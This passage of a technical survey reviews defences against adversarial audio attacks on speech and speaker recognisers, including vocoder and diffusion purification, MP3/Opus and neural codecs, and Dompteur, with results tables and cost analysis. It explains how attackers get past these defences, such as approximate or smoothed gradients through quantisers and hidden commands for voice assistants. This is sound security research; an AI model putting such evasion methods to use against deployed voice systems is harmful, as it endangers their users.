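| Defence | Gradient | Clean | BIM, 0.001 | BIM, 0.01 | BIM, 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner |
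|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | exact | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Vocoder | approximate | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| Vocoder | exact | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| Noise | exact | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 18.9% | 96.9% |
| Noise, then vocoder | approximate | 95.6% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Noise, then vocoder | exact | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 14.4% | 92.8% |

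The vocoder appears almost perfect against attacks that use approximate gradients, but a perturbation of 0.01 defeats it nearly every time when the attacker has exact gradients. The vocoder and the permitted perturbation are the same in both rows, and only the attacker's knowledge of the gradient differs. A longer search did not make up for a poor gradient, since BIM and PGD with the approximation still left the vocoder's accuracy above 99% after 100 steps. The identity gradient failed in the same way against LPC in WaveGuard, as expected if the defence works by obstructing the attacker's gradient.

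The last three rows show that the vocoder adds nothing to random noise once the attacker has exact gradients. Over the twelve attack settings, the combination and noise alone both average 76%. Combining the two also contributes little to the 93%, because the vocoder alone averages 96% with approximate gradients. Several of the twelve settings are attacks that the undefended system mostly withstands, such as single-step attacks and a universal perturbation computed on another model, and these raise every average.

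Joshi and colleagues still recommend the combination. It withstands an attacker who doesn't have the vocoder and keeps most of its accuracy against small perturbations from one who does. The first advantage depends on keeping the vocoder secret, and they used a publicly available implementation. An attacker could train a similar vocoder and use its gradients to approximate those of the original. This might work much better than a cruder approximation, but they report no such test. The second advantage comes from the noise, and speech recognisers tolerate much less noise than this speaker-recognition system did. When Żelasko and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, half the level Joshi and colleagues used, both of their recognisers had word error rates of at least 70%.

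The Mel-feature difficulty also applies here, because the speaker-recognition system takes 80 Mel bands as input. A vocoder that starts from Mel values should therefore hardly hinder an attacker, and with exact gradients it hardly did. The peak perturbation that defeated the vocoder was about 330 on the 16-bit scale, far below the roughly 2,400 needed to defeat WaveGuard's Mel inversion. Much of the difference probably comes from the task, since making a system mistake one speaker for any other is easier than producing a chosen sentence in two transcripts. But a gap would also be expected if WaveGuard's figure partly reflects how hard Griffin-Lim is to differentiate.

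Joshi and colleagues repeated the exact-gradient test on speaker verification, where the system decides whether a voice belongs to the person claimed. The usual measure is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections are equally common. Guessing gives an EER of 50%. The vocoder raised the EER on clean speech from 2.2% to 3.1%. Under BIM with a limit of 0.0001, it cut the EER from 49% to 24%, but at a limit of 0.001 the EER was 50% with or without it. Adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 lowered the EER at the 0.001 limit to 28%, but the EER on clean speech was then 21%, which would make the system useless for logging people in.

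### Vocoders as detectors

A detector like WaveGuard can also use a vocoder as its transformation and compare speaker-similarity scores instead of transcripts. *Adversarial Sample Detection for Speaker Verification by Neural Vocoders* (2021) takes this approach, arguing that a vocoder distorts genuine speech little but removes adversarial perturbations well. The detector can therefore flag audio whose score changes greatly after resynthesis.

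More recent figures suggest that the particular transformation matters little when the attacker is unaware of it. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, set the alarm threshold so that 1% of clean trials triggered it, then measured how many PGD attacks each method caught. Adding faint random noise caught 94.6%, a neural codec 96.0%, and a diffusion-based purifier 94.8%. In WaveGuard's non-adaptive tests on transcripts, resampling likewise did as well as resynthesis. Like a purifier, a detector of this kind is vulnerable once the attacker can compute gradients through the vocoder, though the attacker must also control the score before resynthesis.

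### Diffusion models

By 2026 the vocoder defences had become baselines from an earlier period, and much of the work on purification had moved to diffusion models. These networks learn to remove noise from speech in small steps. A purifier first adds noise to the incoming audio x:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from near 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows, so more steps leave less of the signal and more noise. The network then runs the steps in reverse to estimate clean speech. The added noise should swamp the perturbation, and the network should remove both.

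*De-AntiFake* (2025) credits Wu and colleagues (2023) with bringing the method from images to audio, where it gave the best results of its time on spoken commands. The paper calls transformations such as filtering and compression easy to use but ineffective, and puts WaveGuard in that group, although two of WaveGuard's methods rebuild the waveform. It studies a case where purification can also help an attacker. People add protective perturbations to their recordings to prevent voice cloning, and someone who wants to clone the voice can try to remove them by purification.

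Some diffusion purifiers still need a vocoder. One design for speaker verification purifies the Mel spectrogram and then generates the waveform from it, which according to Bai and colleagues lowers the audio quality. AudioPure, Wu and colleagues' purifier, works directly on the waveform. Bai and colleagues tested which half of its process provides the protection, using a speaker-verification system and an attack that did not account for the defence. The attack raised the EER from 1.25% to 69.35%. The full purifier, with one step of noise, reduced it to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it gave 4.05%, and scaling the audio without adding noise left the EER at 69.35%. The added noise therefore provided nearly all the protection, even though the denoising network took most of the computing time.

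In the adaptive test by Bai and colleagues, where the attack used gradients through the whole system, the EER rose to 41.6% with plain noise of a similar strength but was 10.4% with AudioPure. So the claim that noise provides most of the robustness holds for attackers who don't know about the defence, but the denoiser seems to matter a great deal against those who do. The denoiser may remove the perturbation, or it may make the gradients harder to follow, as Griffin-Lim does. Bai and colleagues ran the attack for 50 steps and describe no averaging over the noise, so a stronger attack could narrow the gap.

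Bai and colleagues' own method replaces part of the random noise with noise that a network computes for each recording to preserve the speaker's identity. With two noising steps, its EER under adaptive attack was 9.4%, about the same as AudioPure's, and it took roughly a quarter of the processing time. A simpler variant that adds the computed noise directly had an EER of 6.7% in the non-adaptive tests but 53.3% under the same adaptive attack, so non-adaptive results again failed to predict which defence would withstand an adaptive attack.

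These attacks were also small, with a peak limit of 30, presumably on the 16-bit scale. That is close to the 0.001 at which Joshi and colleagues' vocoder stopped helping speaker verification. An EER of about 10% at that size compares well with the vocoder's 50%, although the speaker models and attacks differ. The result does not show how the defence performs at the limits of 500 to 4,000 used in WaveGuard's tests.

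Bai and colleagues attacked speaker verification, so their results don't show whether diffusion can keep an attacker's chosen phrase out of a transcript. They did use a large Whisper model to measure how much purification harms transcription. On 1,000 clean LibriSpeech recordings, its WER was 3.9% without purification and 3.2% with AudioPure, so one step of noise did no measurable harm. When Żelasko and colleagues added noise of standard deviation 0.01 without retraining DeepSpeech 2, its clean WER rose from 10.9% to 20.9%. A defender can add more noise if the recogniser tolerates it.

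Purification may remove information that other systems processing the same audio need. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) warns that purification that improves speech recognition can destroy the traces detectors use to identify synthetic speech. A bank that transcribes callers and screens them for cloned voices would therefore have to send the purified audio only to the speech recogniser and protect the deepfake detector another way.

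## Audio codecs and psychoacoustic filtering as alternatives

A defender can rebuild speech before recognition by compressing and decoding it with software already on phones and computers, instead of using LPC, Griffin-Lim or a vocoder. The best-known audio codecs are MP3, AAC and Opus. They run quickly, need no training and keep speech intelligible at ordinary settings. But their designers aimed to preserve the recording itself, not only its spectral description, which affects how well codecs remove a perturbation and how easily an attacker can get around them.

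### What MP3, AAC and Opus discard

*Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) summarises several limits of hearing that codec designers exploit. People can hear a sound only above a certain threshold, which is much higher at very low and very high frequencies. A loud tone raises the threshold at nearby frequencies, and Qin and colleagues used this masking to hide their attack. A loud sound also hides quieter ones at the same frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds after it ends, and more weakly just before it begins.

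An MP3 or AAC encoder splits each short stretch of sound into frequency components and estimates how much error each band can contain before listeners notice. It then rounds the components more coarsely where masking will hide the error. If a component has a value of 1,020 and masking would hide an error of 100, the encoder can round to the nearest multiple of 200 and store 1,000. A perturbation that raises the component to 1,055 then disappears, because the encoder still stores 1,000. With more bits available, the encoder might round to multiples of 20, and the perturbation would survive because the encoder would store 1,020 for the clean component and 1,060 for the attacked one.

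For speech at low bit rates, Opus mainly uses linear prediction with a coded excitation, much like the telephone codecs, and for music it rounds frequency components.

All three codecs return an approximation of the original waveform, including its pitch and much of its phase, whereas LPC with noise excitation and Mel inversion return a new waveform that shares only a spectral description with the original. As a codec's bit rate rises, its output gets closer to its input, and the perturbation passes through with the speech. At very low bit rates, the rounding errors become audible and start to distort the words.

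### Deleting what people can't hear

LPC and the Mel spectrogram both keep the energy of sounds that are masked by louder ones, so an attacker can hide a perturbation among the masked sounds. Eisenhofer and colleagues built a speech recogniser, Dompteur, that deletes masked sounds. They accept that some attacks will always succeed and try to make those attacks audible.

Dompteur extends Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, with the model of hearing from MPEG-1, the standard that includes MP3. Let S(n, k) be the strength of the sound in time frame n at frequency k, and H(n, k) the hearing threshold there, including masking. Dompteur sets a component to zero if

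S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ

and leaves it unchanged otherwise. With Φ = 0 it deletes only what the model predicts people can't hear. With Φ = 12 it also deletes audible components up to 12 dB above the threshold. A second filter removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz.

Eisenhofer and colleagues also retrained the recogniser from scratch on 81 hours of filtered speech from people reading the *Wall Street Journal*. Filtering alone raised the WER of an unmodified Kaldi from 5.9% to 8.7%, so Kaldi had evidently been relying on sounds that people can't hear. Retraining lowered the WER on filtered speech to 6.1%.

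They then attacked 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, with the target phrase "send secret financial report". The attacker knew the whole system, computed gradients through both filters and could make the perturbation as loud as necessary. They ran the attack with four step sizes and kept the quietest successful perturbation for each recording. The last column below gives the ratio of speech energy to perturbation energy in decibels, averaged over 16-millisecond segments, for successful attacks only. A negative value means the perturbation has more energy than the speech.

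| Recogniser and attack | Clean WER | Successes out of 50 | Speech relative to perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, plain attack | 5.90% | 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack hidden by masking | 5.90% | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 6.10% | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 6.45% | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 6.68% | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 7.37% | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 7.83% | 0 | – |

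When Dompteur deleted only inaudible sound (Φ = 0), every attack succeeded, and the perturbation was only about 2 dB louder relative to the speech than in the plain attack on Kaldi. Most of the extra noise came from higher values of Φ, which also delete quiet sounds that people can hear. Dompteur did stop the original masking attack every time, because the filter removed exactly the regions where that attack hid its perturbation.

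Eisenhofer and colleagues emphasise that the attacker had to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. This figure is the difference between the attack at Φ = 12 and the hidden attack on Kaldi, and it is averaged over just the two recordings for which the attack at Φ = 12 succeeded. The result for Φ = 6 is more reliable because 46 attacks succeeded. At that setting, the perturbation was about 13 dB louder than in the hidden attack and 10 dB louder than in the plain one, while clean WER rose by about half a percentage point.

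The failure of every attack at Φ = 14 doesn't show that Dompteur is secure at that setting. As Eisenhofer and colleagues note, an attacker who can change the recording without limit can always replace it with the spoken command, so a successful input must exist. Their attack may have missed it because it sets the gradient to zero wherever the filter sets the sound to zero, so the gradient doesn't show that making a component louder would get it past the filter. At Φ = 6, the attack succeeded on 10 recordings with the smallest step size and 43 with the largest, which suggests that Dompteur's apparent strength comes partly from the difficulty of the search.

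The frequency filter contributed little by itself. The team tried six bands, the narrowest from 500 to 3,000 Hz. Successful attacks were about equally loud in all of them because the attacker moved the perturbation into the frequencies that remained. When the upper limit was 3,000 Hz, only 11 or 12 out of 20 attacks succeeded, compared with at least 17 for the wider bands.

In a listening test, 355 people recruited online rated the sound quality of original and attacked clips. They heard a clear difference between attacks on Dompteur and the masked attack on Kaldi, including in clips of music and birdsong. This supports the claim that Dompteur makes attacks more noticeable, though listeners comparing clips for quality will notice noise more readily than someone who hears a single clip in passing.

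### Codecs in speaker recognition

The Speex and AMR codecs use LPC to compress speech. They code the excitation to match the recording, whereas WaveGuard replaces it with noise. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested both codecs among 22 transformations in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. Their main system had to identify which of ten people was speaking in each of 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, and any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. Most attacks could change each audio sample by at most 0.002, or about 66 on the 16-bit scale.

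The table gives accuracy under attacks designed without accounting for the transformation. PGD ran for 10 or 100 steps. The last two columns show versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack without a peak limit. The low-confidence version barely causes a mistake, while the high-confidence one makes the system score the wrong speaker higher by a wide margin. A constant-rate codec uses the same number of bits for every second of sound, and a variable-rate codec varies the number to maintain quality.

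| Transformation | Clean | PGD, 10 | PGD, 100 | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Rounding to multiples of 512 | 86.8% | 61.2% | 67.2% | 86.8% | 49.9% |
| Random noise | 89.2% | 77.8% | 81.2% | 89.1% | 78.5% |
| Opus | 88.6% | 17.4% | 23.3% | 84.0% | 31.5% |
| Speex | 93.8% | 7.2% | 21.8% | 88.1% | 18.3% |
| AMR | 96.8% | 6.4% | 15.9% | 94.8% | 24.6% |
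| AAC, constant rate | 92.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 83.6% | 8.1% |
| MP3, constant rate | 96.4% | 0% | 0% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| AAC, variable rate | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 89.7% | 0% |
| MP3, variable rate | 99.6% | 0% | 0% | 87.4% | 0% |
| Feature compression | 94.0% | 16.3% | 20.8% | 91.4% | 42.0% |

Every codec undid most low-confidence attacks, but none restored even a third of the recordings under the high-confidence attack or PGD. AMR, for instance, brought accuracy back to 94.8% in the first case and 24.6% in the second. This fits the view that transformations mainly defeat attacks that barely work. Random noise and rounding did much better than any codec against PGD. On clean speech, though, rounding caused more mistakes than any codec, and random noise more than any except Opus.

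The three speech-oriented codecs, Opus, Speex and AMR, protected the system better than MP3 and AAC did. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of LPC, because the codecs ran at different bit rates, from 6.6 kilobits per second for AMR to 24 for constant-rate MP3. Chen and colleagues chose these settings by testing each codec against a single-step attack, the weakest of their gradient attacks, so other settings might have done better against PGD.

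### Why some codecs seemed to resist an informed attacker

Chen and colleagues then let the attacker account for the transformation. For codecs, they used BPDA with the identity function, which runs the real codec in the forward pass but ignores it when computing gradients. This defeated the variable-rate codecs. Under the low-confidence attack, accuracy fell by 70 percentage points with AAC and by 60 with MP3, while noise increased by at most about 4 dB.

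Against the constant-rate codecs, including Speex and AMR, however, PGD with the identity gradient did no better than PGD that ignored the codec. The Carlini-Wagner attack could still succeed because the size of its perturbations was not limited, but they were about 20 dB louder for constant-rate AAC and 18 dB louder for MP3. "Resisting BPDA" here therefore means forcing the attacker to add more noise. The MP3 figure is close to the 15 dB that Carlini and Wagner had needed to get a spoken phrase through MP3.

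The identity gradient works only if the output is close to the input. Chen and colleagues found that rounding and the variable-rate codecs changed the waveform much less than the constant-rate codecs did. They also suggest that constant-rate compression shifts the audio slightly in time, so sample 300 of the output no longer corresponds to sample 300 of the input. An attacker could correct a steady shift by realigning the two waveforms. The difference between the two kinds of codec probably depends more on how heavily each compressed the audio than on whether its bit rate varied, since the variable-rate versions left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

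Results from FAKEBOB, an attack that needs no gradient from the codec, support this reading. FAKEBOB submits many slightly different copies of a recording and uses the system's scores to estimate which changes help the attack. When it queried the system through the codec, accuracy fell from 76% to 23% with constant-rate AAC and from 71% to 54% with constant-rate MP3. With the variable-rate codecs, accuracy rose, perhaps because small input changes trigger abrupt changes in bit rate, which make the estimated gradients unreliable. How strong constant-rate AAC appeared therefore depended on the attack's search method.

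Speex and AMR also failed against a different kind of attack, which garbles a genuine recording of an enrolled speaker until people can't understand it. One version reverses short stretches of the waveform. Without being adapted to the codec, this version succeeded 64% of the time against Speex and 50% against AMR. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the length of the reversed stretches until the defended system accepted the voice, it succeeded 93% of the time against both, nearly as often as without a defence. Because the attack uses the real speaker's voice, a codec that preserves the voice will tend to preserve the attack.

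### Compressing the features instead of the waveform

Feature compression, the most successful of Chen and colleagues' defences, uses k-means clustering to group frames with similar acoustic features, then replaces each group with its average. It doesn't rebuild the sound. At their chosen setting, it reduces one second of speech from about 100 frames to 20. The clustering starts from randomly chosen frames, so the output differs between runs.

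Losing the order of the frames does little harm to speaker identification, but it would scramble a sentence, so the method can't replace LPC or Mel inversion as a defence for speech recognition. Chen and colleagues also tested a form of clustering that preserves the order, but it still shortens the speech and did no better overall.

An attacker could evade feature compression used alone by averaging gradients over the random clustering or by searching for a high-confidence attack. Feature compression helped much more when combined with adversarial training, which includes attacked recordings in the training data. Chen and colleagues tested the combination on a second system with 251 speakers. Under the strongest PGD attack they found, accuracy was 60.62% with the combination and 47.0% with adversarial training alone. Accuracy on clean recordings was also higher with the combination.

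The gain would have looked larger under a weaker attack. When the attacker averaged over 50 random clusterings at each step, the combination kept 85.5% accuracy, compared with 53.8% for adversarial training alone. Averaging over 275 clusterings and taking smaller steps reduced the combination's accuracy to 60.62% on a subset of the recordings. The stronger attack needed 27,500 runs of the model per recording instead of 100, which might matter to an attacker with many recordings to process but not to one who needs only a single success.

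Adding a transformation to adversarial training didn't always help. With waveform smoothing or a lower sampling rate, accuracy under 100-step PGD was about ten points lower than with adversarial training alone. Chen and colleagues didn't combine adversarial training with codecs because the identity gradient was too inaccurate to train with.

### How neural codecs store sound

Neural codecs learn from recordings what to keep. An encoder network converts short stretches of sound into lists of numbers, a quantiser replaces each list with entries from fixed tables, and a decoder network generates a waveform from those entries. Like vocoders, they generate the output with a network, but their training also encourages the output to match the input.

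The quantiser usually applies residual vector quantisation (RVQ). It starts from the encoder's output r₁ and passes it through a series of tables called codebooks. At stage k it chooses the codebook entry qₖ nearest to rₖ and passes on whatever remains:

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − qₖ

The decoder receives the sum of the chosen entries. Using more codebooks leaves a smaller remainder and needs more bits.

For simplicity, suppose the encoder outputs a single number instead of a list. The clean value is 6.4, and four codebooks contain (0, 5, 10), (−2, 0, 2), (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0, 0.1). The quantiser chooses 5, leaving 1.4, then 2, leaving −0.6, and then −0.5, leaving −0.1. These three choices add up to 6.5. If a perturbation raises the value to 6.6, the quantiser makes the same first three choices, so the output is still 6.5 and the perturbation is removed. With a fourth stage, the clean and perturbed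 outputs would be 6.4 and 6.6, which would restore the perturbation exactly.

A perturbation can also push a value across the boundary between two codebook entries. The first codebook maps 7.4 to 5 and 7.6 to 10, so with only one codebook, the quantiser would turn a difference of 0.2 into a difference of 5. To get a perturbation through a neural codec, an attacker has to find such crossings and choose those that lead the recogniser towards an error.

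### Neural codecs and speech recognisers

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, by Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, used three neural codecs (EnCodec, DAC and Mimi) to filter audio before it reached the base versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that learns its features from the raw waveform. The attacks were designed only to cause transcription errors. All the recordings had a peak amplitude of 1, so a perturbation limit of 0.001 is 60 dB below the peak, much quieter than the attacks in WaveGuard's tests.

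The study used uniform random noise as a control, to test whether any noise of the same size would harm the recognisers. At a limit of 0.02, random noise raised Whisper's WER only from 5.3% to 6.1%, while PGD raised it to 95.5%, although the two had similarly poor PESQ scores. At 0.001, the WER was 5.2% with random noise and 38.5% with PGD. The pattern of the perturbation therefore caused nearly all the errors.

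The table gives WER at roughly matched low bit rates. For the 0.001 limit, the attacker ignored the codec. For the 0.005 limit, the attacker ran the real codec but used the identity gradient, averaged over eight slightly noisy copies. The first row has no codec, so both columns show ordinary PGD.

| Codec | Whisper, 0.001 | Whisper, 0.005 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.001 | wav2vec 2.0, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
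| None | 38.5% | 76.8% | 10.1% | 17.4% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 17.5% | 21.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% | 5.7% | 6.9% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Against the attack that did not account for codecs, MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's errors, and the neural codecs reduced them further. On wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus made the transcripts worse than no defence did. This attack had caused few errors in wav2vec 2.0, so the codecs' own distortion probably caused more errors than they prevented. The neural codecs preserved speech much better at these bitrates, scoring 0.92 to 0.96 on a standard measure of intelligibility, compared with 0.84 for MP3 and 0.73 for Opus.

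The bit rates also put the older codecs at a disadvantage. Opus ran at 4.5 kilobits per second and MP3 at its minimum of 8, far below the rates people normally use. The comparison shows that neural codecs make better defences at low bit rates. At higher rates, MP3 and Opus would damage the speech less but would probably also preserve more of the attack.

### The identity gradient and a better substitute

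The 0.005 results for the neural codecs are suspicious. The attacker knew about the codec and had a perturbation limit five times as high, yet Whisper made fewer errors than under the smaller attack that ignored the codec. Extra knowledge and a higher limit can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the attacker must have used them badly.

The identity function approximates a quantiser poorly. In the example with three codebooks, raising the value from 6.4 to 6.6 doesn't change the output, whereas the identity would give a change of 0.2. Raising the value across a boundary makes the output jump, which the identity doesn't capture either. The identity also leaves out the encoder and decoder networks, which determine how a change in the chosen entries affects the waveform. MP3's output stays closer to its input, and the same method raised Whisper's WER through MP3 to 59.2%, and to over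 100% at a limit of 0.01.

Prescott and colleagues therefore replaced the quantiser, during the search only, with a smooth version that blends the codebook entries. The weight of an entry e for an input r is proportional to

exp(−‖r − e‖² / τ)

The smooth quantiser gives nearer codebook entries more weight, and lowering the temperature τ concentrates the weight on the nearest one. With codebook entries 0 and 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the real quantiser returns 0 for inputs of both 0.40 and 0.45, while the smooth one returns 0.12 and 0.27. The attacker can tell from the smooth output that the input is moving towards the point where the real quantiser's choice will change.

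The attack, SoftVQ-PGD, computes gradients through the encoder, the smooth quantiser, the decoder and the recogniser. It lowers the temperature from about 1.0 to 0.1 during the search so that the smooth quantiser approximates the real one more closely. Prescott and colleagues then scored the finished perturbation on the unmodified codec.

SoftVQ-PGD made much more progress than the identity-gradient attack and caused substantially more errors, especially with a small or moderate number of codebooks. When the attack ignored the codec, errors tended to be lowest at an intermediate number of codebooks. SoftVQ-PGD largely removed this advantage, and errors usually fell or levelled off as the number of codebooks grew, except for DAC with Whisper. A defender who chose an intermediate setting to remove the perturbation would therefore damage the speech without gaining the expected protection.

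SoftVQ-PGD doesn't establish a worst case either. Prescott and colleagues used one untuned temperature schedule for all the codecs and tested only attacks that cause errors. It is still unclear how loud a perturbation must be to produce a chosen sentence after passing through a neural codec. Measuring that would give the closest comparison with WaveGuard.

### When exact gradients mislead

Research on images shows that a compression defence can look strong even against attacks that use exact gradients. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed and decoded images before classifying them, and attacked each codec using several kinds of gradient. The table gives the accuracy of a standard image classifier when the attack could change each colour value by at most 4 out of 255. The attacks in the last column used gradients from a separate network trained to imitate the codec.

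| Image codec | No attack | Attack ignores codec | Exact gradient | Identity gradient | Trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 48.8% | 78.8% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 59.5% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 24.0% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% | 39.4% | 29.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 35.9% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 8.7% | 18.7% | 5.2% |

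An attack using exact gradients failed against Hyperprior. Random numbers worked about as well, so the gradients evidently contained no useful information. Using a model trained to imitate the codec instead reduced accuracy from 79% to 1% under the same limit. For HiFiC and CRDR, however, exact gradients worked best. An attacker can't know in advance which kind of gradient will work, so a fair test has to try several and report the lowest accuracy.

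Räber and colleagues' main claim is that realistic reconstructions are harder to attack. HiFiC, a version of Hyperprior trained to produce convincing detail, had a lowest accuracy of 11.8%, compared with 1.0% for Hyperprior. Raising CRDR's realism setting increased its accuracy under attacks using exact gradients from 16.3% to 35.9%. Part of that gap existed before any attack, since the low-realism version made many more mistakes on clean images. With 400 attack steps instead of 10, accuracy was about 19% for high-realism CRDR and 8% for the low-realism version, so realism still helped, but much of the initial protection disappeared.

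Attacks using exact gradients defeated Joshi and colleagues' neural vocoder. This is evidence against realism protecting speech systems in the same way, because if it did, neural vocoders should be better defences than Griffin-Lim or whispered LPC speech. Realistic detail may help only when the codec has discarded so much that the decoder has to generate that detail, and a Mel spectrogram may keep too much of the information that a speaker-recognition system uses.

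None of these codec experiments included LPC with noise excitation or Mel inversion, but an attacker facing those defences must also choose a gradient. Attacks using the identity gradient failed against WaveGuard's LPC step, but those using a differentiable version of LPC succeeded, and Hyperprior's results show that an attack can improve even on exact gradients. An attacker could train a network to imitate the LPC step or the Mel inversion, then use the network's gradients while running the real defence in the forward pass. Hussain and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so the perturbation levels they found are the lowest their own attacks reached, and an attack with better substitute gradients could need less perturbation.

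## Costs and attacks that reconstruction leaves intact

A voice assistant that uses resynthesis as a defence applies it to every command, including those nobody has tampered with. This can make ordinary speech harder to transcribe, delay the response and set off false alarms. Some attacks also use ordinary speech, which resynthesis is meant to preserve, so it does not remove them.

### The effect on legitimate audio

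The drawbacks of reconstruction depend on how the system uses the rebuilt audio. A purifier transcribes the rebuilt audio, so any artefact can cause a wrong word. A detector like WaveGuard compares the transcripts of the original and rebuilt audio. When they agree, it can act on the original's transcript, so users lose no accuracy on the commands it accepts, but they face delays and false alarms.

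In several studies, purification made recognisers less accurate on clean English speech. WaveGuard added two percentage points to Whisper-small's word error rate in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, and neural vocoders added several to DeepSpeech 2's. Retraining the recogniser on reconstructed speech can recover much of the lost accuracy, but only if the defender controls the recogniser. A company that pays for a commercial transcription service usually can't retrain it. Hussain and colleagues present their detector, WaveGuard, as working with any recogniser without retraining.

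For most other kinds of sound, the likely harm has to be inferred from what each representation discards, because there are no direct measurements for LPC or Mel inversion. LPC fits one filter to everything in a window. If a fan is running, the filter describes the speaker and the fan together, and if two people talk at once, ten resonances must represent both voices. A Mel spectrogram adds both voices' energy in each band, and the inversion then estimates phases for the mixture. A recogniser that already makes mistakes in background noise would probably make more after reconstruction.

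LPC with noise excitation should degrade music badly, because it replaces every note with filtered noise. Mel inversion preserves more of the music but blurs notes that are close in pitch. Around 440 Hz, neighbouring semitones are 26 Hz apart, while the band centres of an 80-band Mel spectrogram are about 35 Hz apart. An assistant that identifies songs should therefore do so from the original audio.

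Mel inversion should harm speech in tonal languages less than LPC does, because its narrow low-frequency bands keep much of the pitch. In Chinese, a syllable with the wrong tone is usually written as a different character, which adds a full error to the character error rate (CER). A detector could also have trouble with tonal languages.

Researchers have measured the effect on speaker identity for other reconstructions. Joshi and colleagues' vocoder made speaker verification slightly less accurate on clean speech. *De-AntiFake* measured how diffusion purifiers change speaker embeddings, the lists of numbers that voice-cloning systems use to represent a voice. Purification moved the embeddings of recordings away from those of their clean originals and brought the embeddings of different speakers closer together. LPC with noise excitation keeps the formants, which partly reflect the size of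 the speaker's vocal tract, but it discards pitch, so it probably damages speaker identity more than a vocoder does. An assistant that uses voice recognition to decide whose calendar to read could send the original audio to its speaker recogniser, but this would leave the recogniser without the defence.

### Running time

Hussain and colleagues timed their software on an Intel Xeon processor, averaging over 100 recordings. The last two columns are calculated from their times, on the assumption that the system transcribes the original and the rebuilt audio in parallel and starts the second transcription as soon as the reconstruction is ready.

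| Step | Time | Added delay, DeepSpeech | Added delay, Lingvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech transcription | 2.540 s | – | – |
| Lingvo transcription | 4.212 s | – | – |
| Quantisation | 0.001 s | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Shelf filtering | 0.035 s | 1% | 1% |
| Resampling | 0.148 s | 6% | 4% |
| Mel inversion | 0.569 s | 22% | 14% |
| LPC | 0.781 s | 31% | 19% |

When the two transcriptions run in parallel, only the transformation adds delay, and Hussain and colleagues describe it as the only overhead. However, the system still has to do both transcriptions. With DeepSpeech and Mel inversion, total processor time rises from 2.54 to 5.65 seconds per recording. A purifier needs only one transcription.

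The percentages depend heavily on the recogniser. If a faster model on a graphics card took a tenth of a second, a reconstruction that took more than half a second would account for most of the delay. But LPC needn't be slow. With 400-sample windows and an order of 20, estimating and applying the filter takes roughly 17,000 multiplications per window, or about 1.3 million per second of speech. A modern processor can do that in a few milliseconds at most, so most of the 0.781 seconds probably comes from the way the software was written.

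These times were also measured on complete recordings, whereas a streaming recogniser produces text while the person is still talking. LPC suits streaming because it can rebuild each 25-millisecond window soon after it arrives. Griffin-Lim is harder to adapt because it normally refines the phases of the whole recording over many passes. A streaming version would have to choose each frame's phases using only a little of the audio that follows, which might lower the quality.

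Comparing transcripts adds further delay to a streaming detector. After only two or three words, one mistake can change a large share of the characters, so an early decision would be unreliable. A voice assistant can wait until the end of the command before acting. Live captions would have to appear late or risk being withdrawn after the viewer has read them.

In *Whispering Under the Eaves*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured the delay of a different reconstruction on live speech. Their program, AudioShield, passes a speaker's voice through an autoencoder on a laptop to stop eavesdroppers from transcribing it. This took 409 milliseconds, compared with about 6 for methods that add prepared noise. They consider the delay acceptable for real-time use, although people in a conversation might well notice it.

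### When attacks are rare

Suppose one command in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of legitimate commands. For every 10,000 commands, it flags the one attack and about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate commands, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

In general, if a fraction p of commands are attacks, and the detector flags a fraction d of attacks and a fraction f of legitimate commands, the share of alarms that are genuine is

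pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be genuine. WaveGuard's experiments are far too small to show whether it can achieve that rate. At the chosen thresholds, LPC and Mel inversion wrongly flagged none of the 100 clean clips, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of that result. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence would take about 30,000 clean clips with no false alarms.

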